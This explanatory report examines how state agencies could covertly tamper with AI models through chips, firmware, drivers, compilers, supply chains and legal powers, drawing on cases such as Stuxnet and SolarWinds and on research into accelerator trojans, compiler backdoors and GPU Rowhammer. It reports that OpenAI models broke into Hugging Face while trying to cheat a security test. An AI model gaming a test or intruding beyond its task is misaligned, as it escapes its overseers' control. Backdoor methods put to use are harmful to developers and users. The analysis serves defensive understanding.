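The fast16 driver had no digital signature, and the Windows versions of 2005 didn't generally require one. As Windows became stricter, attackers needed a way to make their drivers look legitimate.

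Stuxnet's makers used other companies' signing keys. The malware was designed to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the people operating the equipment (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, 2011). It did this through Windows drivers, the first of which carried a valid signature from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company. The certificate authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July 2010, according to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin. The next day, the security company ESET found a new driver signed with JMicron's key (*Win32/Stuxnet Signed Binaries*, 2010). Realtek and JMicron both had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu.

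It is unclear how the attackers got the keys. Kaspersky wrote at the time that discussion had narrowed to theft by malware or help from an insider. Investigators later found Duqu, a related spying program with a driver signed in the name of a third Taiwanese hardware company. Stuxnet was discovered in June 2010, about three years after it entered Iran, because it had spread beyond its target and was crashing computers. Journalists and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not formally acknowledged responsibility.

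In 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ stole two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates and published them, and other criminals soon used them to sign malware. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them. The theft doesn't show that anyone could sign NVIDIA's GPU firmware, which uses separate keys, and most AI clusters run Linux rather than Windows. Still, if a criminal group could steal signing keys from NVIDIA, an intelligence agency could presumably try to steal more useful ones.

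The makers of Flame, a spying program that researchers exposed in May 2012, forged a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. They did this by exploiting a weakness in an old hash function, MD5, so they didn't need a stolen key. An infected computer could use the certificate to send other computers on its network a fake Windows update, which they would accept as genuine. Microsoft withdrew trust from the certificates involved within days. *The Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed Western officials, that the United States and Israel had developed Flame to gather intelligence on Iran. AMD's use of a weak hash function in its microcode checks, which Google discovered, was a similar mistake beneath the operating system.

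### A genuine update from a compromised supplier

An attacker who breaks into a supplier can have it sign malicious code, which removes the need to forge a signature. SolarWinds sold a network-management product called Orion, and intruders placed a program on the machine that compiled it. When a build began, the program swapped one source file for an altered version, then restored the original afterwards. The finished product therefore contained a backdoor that did not appear in the stored source code, much as in Thompson's attack, though the intruders did not corrupt the compiler.

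SolarWinds signed the compromised update and sent it out in 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the intruders then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The security firm FireEye discovered the operation that December while investigating a theft of its own tools. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and described the aim as espionage. Russia denied responsibility.

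This is probably the most relevant precedent for a closed program such as ptxas or a GPU driver, because comparing hashes wouldn't expose a change that every customer had received. The disadvantage for the agency is that security teams at thousands of companies could then examine the altered program.

### Equipment in transit, disk firmware and front companies

Interdiction means intercepting equipment on its way to a buyer, altering it and sending it on. An internal NSA newsletter from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014 from Edward Snowden's documents, describes staff doing this with servers, routers and other network devices to spy on the buyers. They opened the packages, installed implants that would later contact the agency, and resealed the packages. A photograph shows workers opening a Cisco box. Cisco complained to President Obama that such practices damaged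 trust in American technology.

Agencies can also put an implant into firmware without intercepting a parcel. In 2015 the Russian company Kaspersky described a module that rewrote the firmware of hard disks from about a dozen brands. The module could survive reformatting the disk and reinstalling the operating system, and it created storage hidden from ordinary software. Kaspersky attributed it to a spy group it called the Equation Group, and said the group used it only against a few valuable targets. Kaspersky didn't name a country, but later leaks and former officials' accounts point to the NSA.

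The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG in 1970. The Swiss company sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, and the agencies weakened the machines' ciphers so they could read customers' messages. Most of the company's employees apparently didn't know. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. *The Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the arrangement in 2020, using an internal CIA history. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry then found that Swiss intelligence had known about it since 1993.

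In 2024, Israel's intelligence service used a front company to sell Hezbollah pagers with explosives hidden in their batteries. The pagers carried the name of a Taiwanese brand, Gold Apollo. Thousands of them exploded on 17 September, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000. The operation became public when Israel set off the devices, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged in November that he had approved it.

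These cases show that an agency can alter hardware before it reaches the buyer, and can do it at scale if it controls the seller. Nobody is likely to set up a front company that sells convincing copies of NVIDIA's newest chips. But a cluster also contains network cards, switches, power supplies and storage from many smaller suppliers, and an agency might find one of those suppliers easier to buy, infiltrate or, in its own country, compel.

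### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny chips to server motherboards during manufacture. The boards came from Supermicro, a Californian company that has since become a major supplier of AI servers. The magazine cited 17 unnamed sources and reported that the chips had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

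Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story. In 2021 it published a second article, in which former officials described a long US investigation into tampering with Supermicro's products. Supermicro rejected that article too.

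No one appears to have publicly produced one of the altered boards in the eight years since. Such an attack is feasible. In 2019 the researcher Monta Elkins showed that he could add a small chip to a Cisco firewall at home with about $200 of equipment. But if nearly 30 companies had received the boards, somebody should have been able to show one by now. The report is therefore weak evidence that China did this, and the case for covert entry doesn't depend on it.

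### Ways into an AI cluster

An agency may not need a supplier's help if it can exploit a flaw in the supplier's software. NVIDIA publishes security bulletins for its GPU drivers several times a year, and the 2025 bulletins list flaws that could let an attacker gain higher privileges or tamper with data. In October 2025 the French security firm Quarkslab described two memory bugs in NVIDIA's open kernel modules, which outsiders can examine because the source is public.

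Containers are another weak point. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives the software inside a container access to the machine's GPUs. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in the toolkit that could let a malicious container take control of the whole machine. NVIDIA had issued a fix by then. The flaw is most serious in clouds where customers share hardware, because an attacker could rent space and might reach another customer's data or models.

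Servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely, even when its main processors are off. Someone who controls it can often replace firmware on the rest of the server. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's widely used controller software that let attackers bypass the login. The flaw received the highest possible severity score, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed in June that attackers were using it. In September another firm, Binarly, reported flaws in Supermicro's controllers that could let someone with administrator access install malicious firmware despite the signature check. One of these flaws bypassed a fix that Supermicro had issued in January.

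Vendors released patches for these flaws, but operators still have to install them on thousands of machines, which can mean interrupting a training run. A well-defended developer will keep its management controllers on a separate network that outsiders can't reach. An attacker who gets in through a flaw still has to avoid discovery and find something useful to change.

AI systems are making such flaws easier to find. In July, OpenAI reported that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test (Epoch AI, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). They used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the two companies' systems. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so an agency that directed similar models at a chosen target might do better.

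In the summer of 2026, AI models' hacking abilities still had limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios but only 19 of 197 challenges in another set. Tests like these can understate what a model can do. UK AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced models, limits a model to 2.5 million tokens of text in one set of its cyber tests. In a separate experiment, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that results would probably still improve with more.

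Defenders can use the same systems. Zero Day reports that SentinelOne's researchers had the fast16 sample from 2019 but couldn't work out its purpose until they turned to AI. They later turned the investigation into an eight-stage test for AI models. According to MalwareTips' *Nuclear-Sabotage Malware Benchmark Trips Up Most Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model that had finished the test when they published results in July. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), an announcement for a September event, says that two of six model families completed it and that both made real errors. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, a repost of the researchers' article, says that AI companies have deliberately pursued the ability to find vulnerabilities, while much less is known about how well models do other security work. Finding vulnerabilities may therefore have become easier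 sooner than working out what a strange driver does.

The closed parts of the training stack may favour the attacker a little more. NVIDIA can search its own source code with AI and fix what it finds, but its licence forbids customers from reverse engineering the binaries, and a foreign agency would ignore that. But AI doesn't remove the need for inside knowledge. Even with an easy way into the victim's computers, fast16's makers would still have had to learn which simulations the engineers were running and which numbers to change.

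### No known case involving an AI model

No public case shows a state altering an AI model through hardware, firmware or drivers. But the record shows that capable agencies can get into these layers, and fast16 shows that at least one group could use a driver to change specific numerical results.

The absence of a known case isn't very reassuring. SolarWinds customers had the altered updates for about nine months before FireEye raised the alarm. Stuxnet went unnoticed for about three years, and fast16 went without a public explanation for more than 20. An operation that began when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would be less than four years old. The known cases are also a biased sample, because most came to light through a leak, a crash or an infection that spread too far. A more careful operation might have left no public trace.

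The precedents are also much stronger evidence for sabotage than for subversion. fast16 made certain answers wrong, and Stuxnet made machines wear out. Spies have often added backdoors to ordinary software, but there they could write the malicious instructions directly. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand, and no known operation has used a lower layer to put a chosen behaviour into them.

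## Access by law, by agreement and by mandated chip features

An intelligence agency doesn't have to break into a supplier if its government can order or persuade the supplier to help. The law may let officials obtain data that a company holds, such as files on a rented server, and may also let them compel technical help, such as unlocking a phone. To alter a model through a driver, a firmware update or a cloud service, a government would need the power to make a company secretly change its product. That is a stronger power, and a government that can read a company's data doesn't necessarily have it.

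### American law

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. American communications companies must provide whatever information, facilities or assistance the collection requires, and keep the collection secret. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, reportedly to cover data centres. The law therefore applies to cloud providers, but probably not to chip makers that only sell hardware.

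Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, after the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up a House bill to renew it. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that a court had already approved collection until 17 March 2027, and that companies must comply for as long as that approval lasts. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a hearing in November that the lapse hadn't substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies began to refuse. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) suggests that a renewal by the incoming Democratic Congress would probably bring stricter warrant requirements for searching the collected data for information about Americans. Those requirements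 wouldn't change much for a foreign AI developer that rents American machines.

Section 702 is a poor basis for tampering with a model, because the assistance it compels has to serve the collection of intelligence. An order to copy a foreign developer's files might qualify, but changing the developer's weights doesn't collect anything. The help must also interfere as little as possible with the service the target receives. In 2003 a federal appeals court relied on similar wording in the criminal wiretap law when it refused to let the FBI use a car's emergency-assistance system as a microphone, because the system would have stopped working for the driver.

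A government order for data can lead a company to change its software secretly. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo's management had agreed to a program, written in 2015, that searched all customers' incoming email on behalf of US intelligence. According to the report, Yahoo's security team hadn't been told about the program, but found it within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. Yahoo called the report misleading.

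The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue the orders they need to make their other decisions effective. In 2016 the FBI used it to obtain an order against Apple over an iPhone that a gunman in San Bernardino, California, had used. The order required Apple to write a version of the phone's operating system without the limits on guessing passcodes, and to sign it so that the phone would accept it. This is the closest American precedent for making a supplier sign altered low-level software, and the same reasoning could apply to NVIDIA's firmware keys. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case when someone else unlocked the phone. A judge in New York had rejected a similar request, so the law remains unsettled. The Act can also be used only in support of an existing case, such as a search warrant, and it's hard to think of a warrant that would require altering a model.

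The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders and direct how the company allocates materials and services. It clearly covers chip makers and cloud providers, but under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can generally reject an order for something it doesn't supply. More importantly, the Act helps the government get goods and services for itself or for national defence, so it has no obvious use for secretly altering what a company delivers to someone else.

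None of these laws clearly lets the US government require a company to tamper with a model. But an agency could do so itself or with a willing company's help. The president can authorise covert action, including sabotage abroad, by signing a written finding. A finding can't authorise a breach of the Constitution or a US statute, and the law forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. Sabotaging a foreign laboratory's training run could therefore be lawful in the United States, although it would presumably be a crime in the country where the laboratory is. A secret loyalty in a chatbot that Americans use would be very hard to reconcile with the same law.

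Paying a willing company to cooperate may also cost an agency less than buying one outright, as the CIA did with Crypto AG. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the random-number generator Dual EC the default in one of its products. Cryptographers had suspected since 2007 that Dual EC contained an NSA backdoor. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

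### Britain, Australia and China

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers require a change to a product. A technical capability notice can oblige a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to carry out warrants, including by removing encryption it has applied. The term "telecommunications operator" is broad enough to include services that store people's files, so it probably covers cloud providers, but it fits chip makers less well. A judicial commissioner has to approve each notice, and the company must not reveal that the notice exists.

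In January 2025 the British government reportedly gave Apple such a notice, demanding access to the encrypted backups of users worldwide. Apple's Advanced Data Protection kept the keys on users' devices, so Apple would have had to redesign the product to comply. Instead, it withdrew the feature from Britain the following month. US officials said in August that Britain had dropped the demand, and newspapers reported in the autumn that a new notice applied only to British users. The case shows that a democratic government has tried to use a secret order to change a product worldwide, that a large company can resist, and that such an order can leak. But the purpose was to read data, and the warrants that these notices support are for obtaining information.

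A less familiar British power, the national security notice, may go further. It can require an operator in the United Kingdom to help an intelligence service do its work under other laws, some of which let ministers authorise interference with computers. In principle, that might include helping an agency alter a customer's software. No such use is publicly known, and a commissioner would have to agree that the notice was necessary and proportionate.

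Australia's 2018 assistance law is more explicit about which companies it covers. They include firms that supply data-processing devices or develop or update software likely to be used in Australia, so a GPU maker with Australian customers could be covered. A technical assistance notice requires help that a company can already give, while a technical capability notice can require it to build something new. The kinds of help listed in the law include modifying a service and concealing covert work. The law forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology, but it may allow a weakness aimed at a particular person's equipment. Of the laws considered here, this one comes closest to describing an altered driver for a single developer. An order would still need a law-enforcement or national security purpose, and it couldn't replace a warrant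 where the law requires one. Published figures cover the police but not the intelligence agencies, and most of the requests they count are voluntary.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is much vaguer. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep its secrets, and Article 14 lets the agencies ask for that help. Alibaba's cloud business and Huawei's chip business clearly fall under the law, while TSMC, in Taiwan, is outside Beijing's practical control. Lawyers engaged by Huawei argued that the law doesn't authorise an order to plant a backdoor. The legal scholar Donald Clarke replied that whether a company can refuse matters more than the wording, and that no Chinese court would reliably protect a company that refused. He seems right, which makes the text a poor guide to what Beijing can require. Since 2021 China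 has also required companies to report flaws in their network products to the government within 48 hours, which could give its agencies early notice of flaws they could exploit.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

So far governments have mostly argued about chip features they want to require openly. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify the location of advanced chips they export. The US government had banned the export of NVIDIA's best chips to China, but smugglers were selling them there anyway.

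NVIDIA designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the export rules. Washington restricted it too in April 2025, then agreed in July to let sales resume. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and submit documents. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features and that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips already contained mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The regulator published no technical evidence that the chips contained such technology.

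NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. In a post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, compared a built-in kill switch to the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt phone calls. The US government proposed using the chip in 1993, with government agencies keeping a copy of each chip's key. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way around the key-recovery system, and the project later collapsed. Reber argued that a kill switch would likewise be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. He said features such as remotely wiping a lost phone were different because they were optional software that the user controlled.

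The comparison fits a kill switch reasonably well, since someone would have to keep the keys that operate it. It fits a simple location check less well, because the check doesn't give anyone access to what the chip is computing. Customers can't independently confirm NVIDIA's denial, because much of the firmware is closed-source.

Later that month Reuters reported that US officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. This showed that US officials were willing to interfere with shipments, but it wasn't evidence of a backdoor in the chips, because the trackers were separate devices, some of them in the packaging.

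By December 2025 NVIDIA had developed its own location software. According to TRT World, customers could choose to install it, and it estimated a chip's location from delays in communication with NVIDIA's servers. ynet calls the company's monitoring tool Fleet Intelligence and says it launched that month. The chip industry's trade association, to which NVIDIA belongs, nevertheless described the bill's tracking requirements in March 2026 as untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said NVIDIA's staff had privately told him that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the staff never put this in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

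The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The bill gained support in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed the package. Two other measures in the package, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment but don't require anything inside the chip.

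That same week NVIDIA said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use its tracking tool. This weakens the distinction Reber drew in 2025, because the software will no longer be optional for those customers, though they will still know it is there.

Washington and Beijing each have a reasonable case. Washington wants to enforce its export rules, and The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* cites charges this year over a conspiracy to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars. Beijing can point to the NSA's record of altering equipment in transit, and to a bill that would require an American company to track machines in other countries. But Beijing has produced no evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and it also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. NVIDIA is right that a central control could attract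 attackers, though it has a commercial interest in selling to as many countries as possible.

### What a location check can do to a model

The Chip Security Act, as drafted in November, would allow facility inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chips themselves. In the last of these, often called a ping, a server whose location is known sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key and sends it back. If the reply takes t seconds and signals travel along optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, the chip can be no further away than

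d = 200,000 × t / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. Slow equipment can make the chip seem further away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone has copied the key. Neither this exchange nor an off switch reads or changes any weights.

A monitoring program like NVIDIA's needs more access to a machine than a ping does. If the program can only read information about the chips, someone who takes control of it learns what equipment a developer has and how heavily it is used. An agency could use that information to plan an attack, but would need more access to carry one out. If the program has administrator rights and installs its own updates, the same intruder could run new code on the machines that train the model.

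An agency could alter a model through the update channel only if four conditions were met. The channel must accept new code, and that code must run with enough privilege to affect the model's memory or instructions. The agency must have the vendor's signature or a way around it. The developer must be unable to refuse the update, or at least unlikely to inspect it. NVIDIA's ordinary driver and firmware updates already meet most of these conditions, so a location law would add less danger than it might seem.

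A law could require AI chips to report regularly to an outside server. A developer can now keep a training cluster off the internet and delay updates until it has tested them, but the reporting requirement would remove some of that protection. Whoever ran the server would also know which chip belonged to which customer, making it easier to send an altered update to a single customer.

A September study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by ynet, found that pings were the most effective and economical method but could reveal smuggling only afterwards and couldn't disable a chip. Foster therefore plans a bill for early 2027, stricter than the present one, that would require chips to have a valid licence to run. Sharma (2026) writes in *'Kill switch'* that remote disabling usually works through software, firmware or licensing, and that a chip could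 also block specific workloads. A chip that does this has to recognise something about what it is running, and that ability would also be useful to a saboteur. Sharma knows of no widely documented case in which NVIDIA, AMD or Intel has acknowledged disabling a customer's chips over export controls.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also pressure the developer itself. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had special versions called Claude Gov. The contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop those two restrictions.

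On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic didn't agree. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

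The Pentagon's written justification claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and the model might contain backdoors. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this justification in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It found that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and can't see what users ask. Deployed models don't change by themselves, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an old one. The court also ruled that the government unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

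Classified deployment gives officials control over how they use their copy of a model, but no access to its training. They see the model's answers, and they and their cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the company can influence a model's operation only before deployment. Whoever runs the machines could in principle alter the copy stored there, but this would affect only the government's own users. To change the model everyone else uses, officials would need Anthropic's help or a separate way into its training systems. Anthropic also holds a Top Secret clearance, which may make quiet requests easier because some of its staff can already discuss classified work.

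On 25 September a second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result under another law, upholding a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that Anthropic does so when it trains restrictions into Claude. The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered only hostile or deceptive conduct.

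By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that any application developer who can send updates might now count as a risk. By the same reasoning, NVIDIA would too, since its driver updates affect deeper layers of the system than Anthropic's models do.

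In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

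In the dispute, officials wanted Anthropic to remove contract terms, which it has no technical means of enforcing on Claude Gov. Nothing suggests that they asked for a secret change to a model. Because Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, no court has decided whether the Act could force a developer to retrain a model. The episode may make other companies less willing to refuse a private request. But Anthropic refused in public and won one of its two cases. Its valuation also rose above $900 billion, according to a report the appeals court cited. A secret order would be harder to resist publicly, since the company might not be allowed to tell anyone about it.

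### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Developers also give outsiders access by agreement. Since 2024, British and American government institutes have tested some companies' models before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators are supposed to be independent third parties, not necessarily government officials.

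The agreement determines what an evaluator can see. An evaluator who tests a model over the internet sees only its answers, while one who works inside the company might also read training records, internal test results and reports of security incidents. Neither needs permission to change weights, training data or cluster software, and a careful developer wouldn't give it.

An evaluator could still be useful to an intelligence agency. The makers of fast16 had to know which versions of which programs their victims used, and someone inside a laboratory could learn the equivalent for a training run. An agency might recruit an evaluator, or break into the evaluator's computer and read the same documents. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting evaluators to read-only accounts on separate machines and withholding details of the cluster. Evaluators might also notice tampering that the developer's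 staff missed, particularly if they could repeat tests on their own equipment.

### When another government uses the access

Critics of compelled access often say that access built for one government will eventually be used by another. Their most common recent example is Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state. In late 2024, the White House said the group had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The hackers reached some of the systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, which a 1994 law requires them to be able to carry out. The FBI and CISA said the hackers had copied information about some of these law-enforcement requests. China denied involvement.

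Salt Typhoon only partly supports the critics. The hackers seem to have entered mainly through stolen passwords and known flaws in network equipment, and to have reached the wiretap systems only once they were inside. Without the wiretap law, they could still have stolen call records and listened to some conversations. But the law put valuable information, such as whose phones the US government was monitoring, where a foreign intelligence service could reach it.

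Two other cases are better examples of attackers using the access itself. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders at Vodafone Greece activated wiretapping software already present in the company's telephone switches and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2012, intruders altered firewall software made by the American company Juniper. The software used the suspect Dual EC generator, and the intruders replaced one number in the generator, which would have let whoever chose the new number decrypt customers' traffic. Bloomberg later reported that investigators had linked the intrusion to a Chinese group.

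An intruder who took over a mandated chip system could do whatever that system could do. A foreign agency could learn where chips are by taking over a server that only sends pings, and might be able to stop other countries' training runs by taking over a licensing server. To keep an intruder from using such a system to alter models, the Commerce Department could require that any location mechanism be unable to install software, and could let customers inspect the code that runs it.

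## Altering how a trained model runs

An agency that gets into a lower layer, through theft, legal powers or a supplier's help, still has to change what a model does. Most published experiments tamper with inference, the process of running a trained model to get answers. Researchers can do this with a downloaded model, so it's much cheaper to study than tampering with a training run.

To run a model, a computer copies the weights from storage into a chip's memory, and the chip follows compiled instructions that apply those weights to the user's input. In altered execution, the stored weights are clean and match their recorded hash, but the machine computes something else because someone has changed the copy in memory, the compiled instructions or the chip's circuits. This differs from altered weights, where the stored file itself contains numbers the developer didn't intend.

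If θ stands for the stored weights and x for an input, the developer expects the machine to compute f(θ, x). A machine with altered execution computes one of these instead:

f(θ + δ, x) or g(θ, x)

Here δ is a change that exists only in memory or inside the chip, and g is a different program from the one the developer wrote. The hash of the file depends only on θ, so it is correct in both cases. fast16 altered the execution of simulation software in this way. A developer could also hash the copy in memory, which would catch a changed weight if the program reading the memory has not been tampered with. It wouldn't catch altered instructions or a circuit that swaps weights on their way into the calculation.

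Altering execution also affects only the machines that were tampered with, so the same model file behaves normally on clean hardware. This leaves less evidence, but the attacker has to tamper with every machine whose output they want to change.

### Trojans in AI accelerators

In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Clements and Lao describe their work as the first to apply hardware trojans to neural networks. They used small networks that read handwritten digits. They could make a chosen image produce a chosen answer by altering about 0.03% of the neurons in one layer, with no visible effect on results for the test data. They also warned that a government might press a chip designer or factory to tamper with products for export. But their attacker had the finished model before the chip was made. That might be true for a chip with a model wired into it, but not for a GPU.

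In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues built a hardware trojan that stays dormant until someone programs it. They added it to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx (now part of AMD) that was running a model for recognising traffic signs. Once programmed, the trojan replaced 30 of the model's parameters as they entered the accelerator. When a trigger patch covered 6.25% of the picture, the device mistook a stop sign for a right-of-way sign 78.15% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 94%, the same as for the clean model on that device. The extra circuits made the accelerator 0.24% larger and didn't slow it down.

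Like a hash check, a standard search for backdoors would fail here because it examines the model outside the accelerator. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the accelerator's answers with those of the same model running in ordinary software. This could expose a wrong answer, but only if the test pictures happened to include the trigger.

The attacker needs access twice, first to insert the trojan during the chip's design or manufacture, and later to obtain the finished model and load the replacement values. Warnecke and colleagues think states could manage both. But their experiment made each step easier than it would be in practice. They used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, so they didn't have to get the trojan through a factory undetected. They also loaded the replacement values by reconfiguring the chip, so they didn't test a secret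 channel into a finished chip. On a GPU, a firmware update might serve as that channel.

The trojan also identified the model by where its parameters were in memory. The researchers note that shuffling the parameters would stop the trojan from finding the right ones. A developer might do this by accident when releasing a new version.

### Compilers

A compromised deep-learning compiler can alter a model's behavior more easily than a compromised circuit can, because the compiler receives a description of the whole model and turns it into routines for the chip. In ImpNet, a backdoor that Clifford and colleagues described in 2022, the compiler adds instructions that check the input for a trigger and change the output when it is present. Inspecting the training data or the weights won't reveal the backdoor, because it isn't in either.

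Unlike the Xilinx trojan, ImpNet doesn't depend on particular weights, so an attacker who controls the compiler could put the same backdoor into each new version of a model. That makes it a more worrying precedent for AI developers, who replace their models often. It is less clear how useful such a backdoor would be in a language model. A few extra instructions can force a classifier to give one wrong label. Making a coding assistant write subtly insecure software is harder, and the compiled program would probably need extra weights trained for the purpose. An engineer might notice the memory and computing time those weights would use.

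NVIDIA's ptxas works at a lower level. It receives individual GPU routines, such as a matrix multiplication, without a description of the model they belong to. An agency that compromised ptxas could corrupt a calculation fairly easily, but would have less information for recognising a particular model.

An attacker can also exploit an honest compiler. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can prepare a model so that its hidden behaviour appears only after a compiler has made its ordinary changes. Hashing the model file would help only if the developer had a trustworthy hash from before the attacker changed it.

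### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer is a way to change data in memory without permission to write to it. A program reads one row of memory cells so rapidly that electrical charge leaks from the neighbouring rows, until a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Researchers have known about the problem in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. They found only eight bits they could flip in the part of the memory they tested, but one was enough to ruin a model. A 16-bit weight has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that encode a number e, and ten bits for the fraction m. For ordinary values, the weight is

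w = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to e, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. When the researchers did this to five image classifiers, average accuracy fell from 71% to under 0.1%. Flipping bits in the fraction had almost no effect. Anyone who checked the model's answers would have noticed the damage from the exponent flips.

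The researchers had turned off error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reports that NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn ECC on, and that this slows machine-learning tasks by up to 10%. Two more attacks, GeForge and GDDRHammer, followed in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and found most vulnerable. Cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory resisted the attacks.

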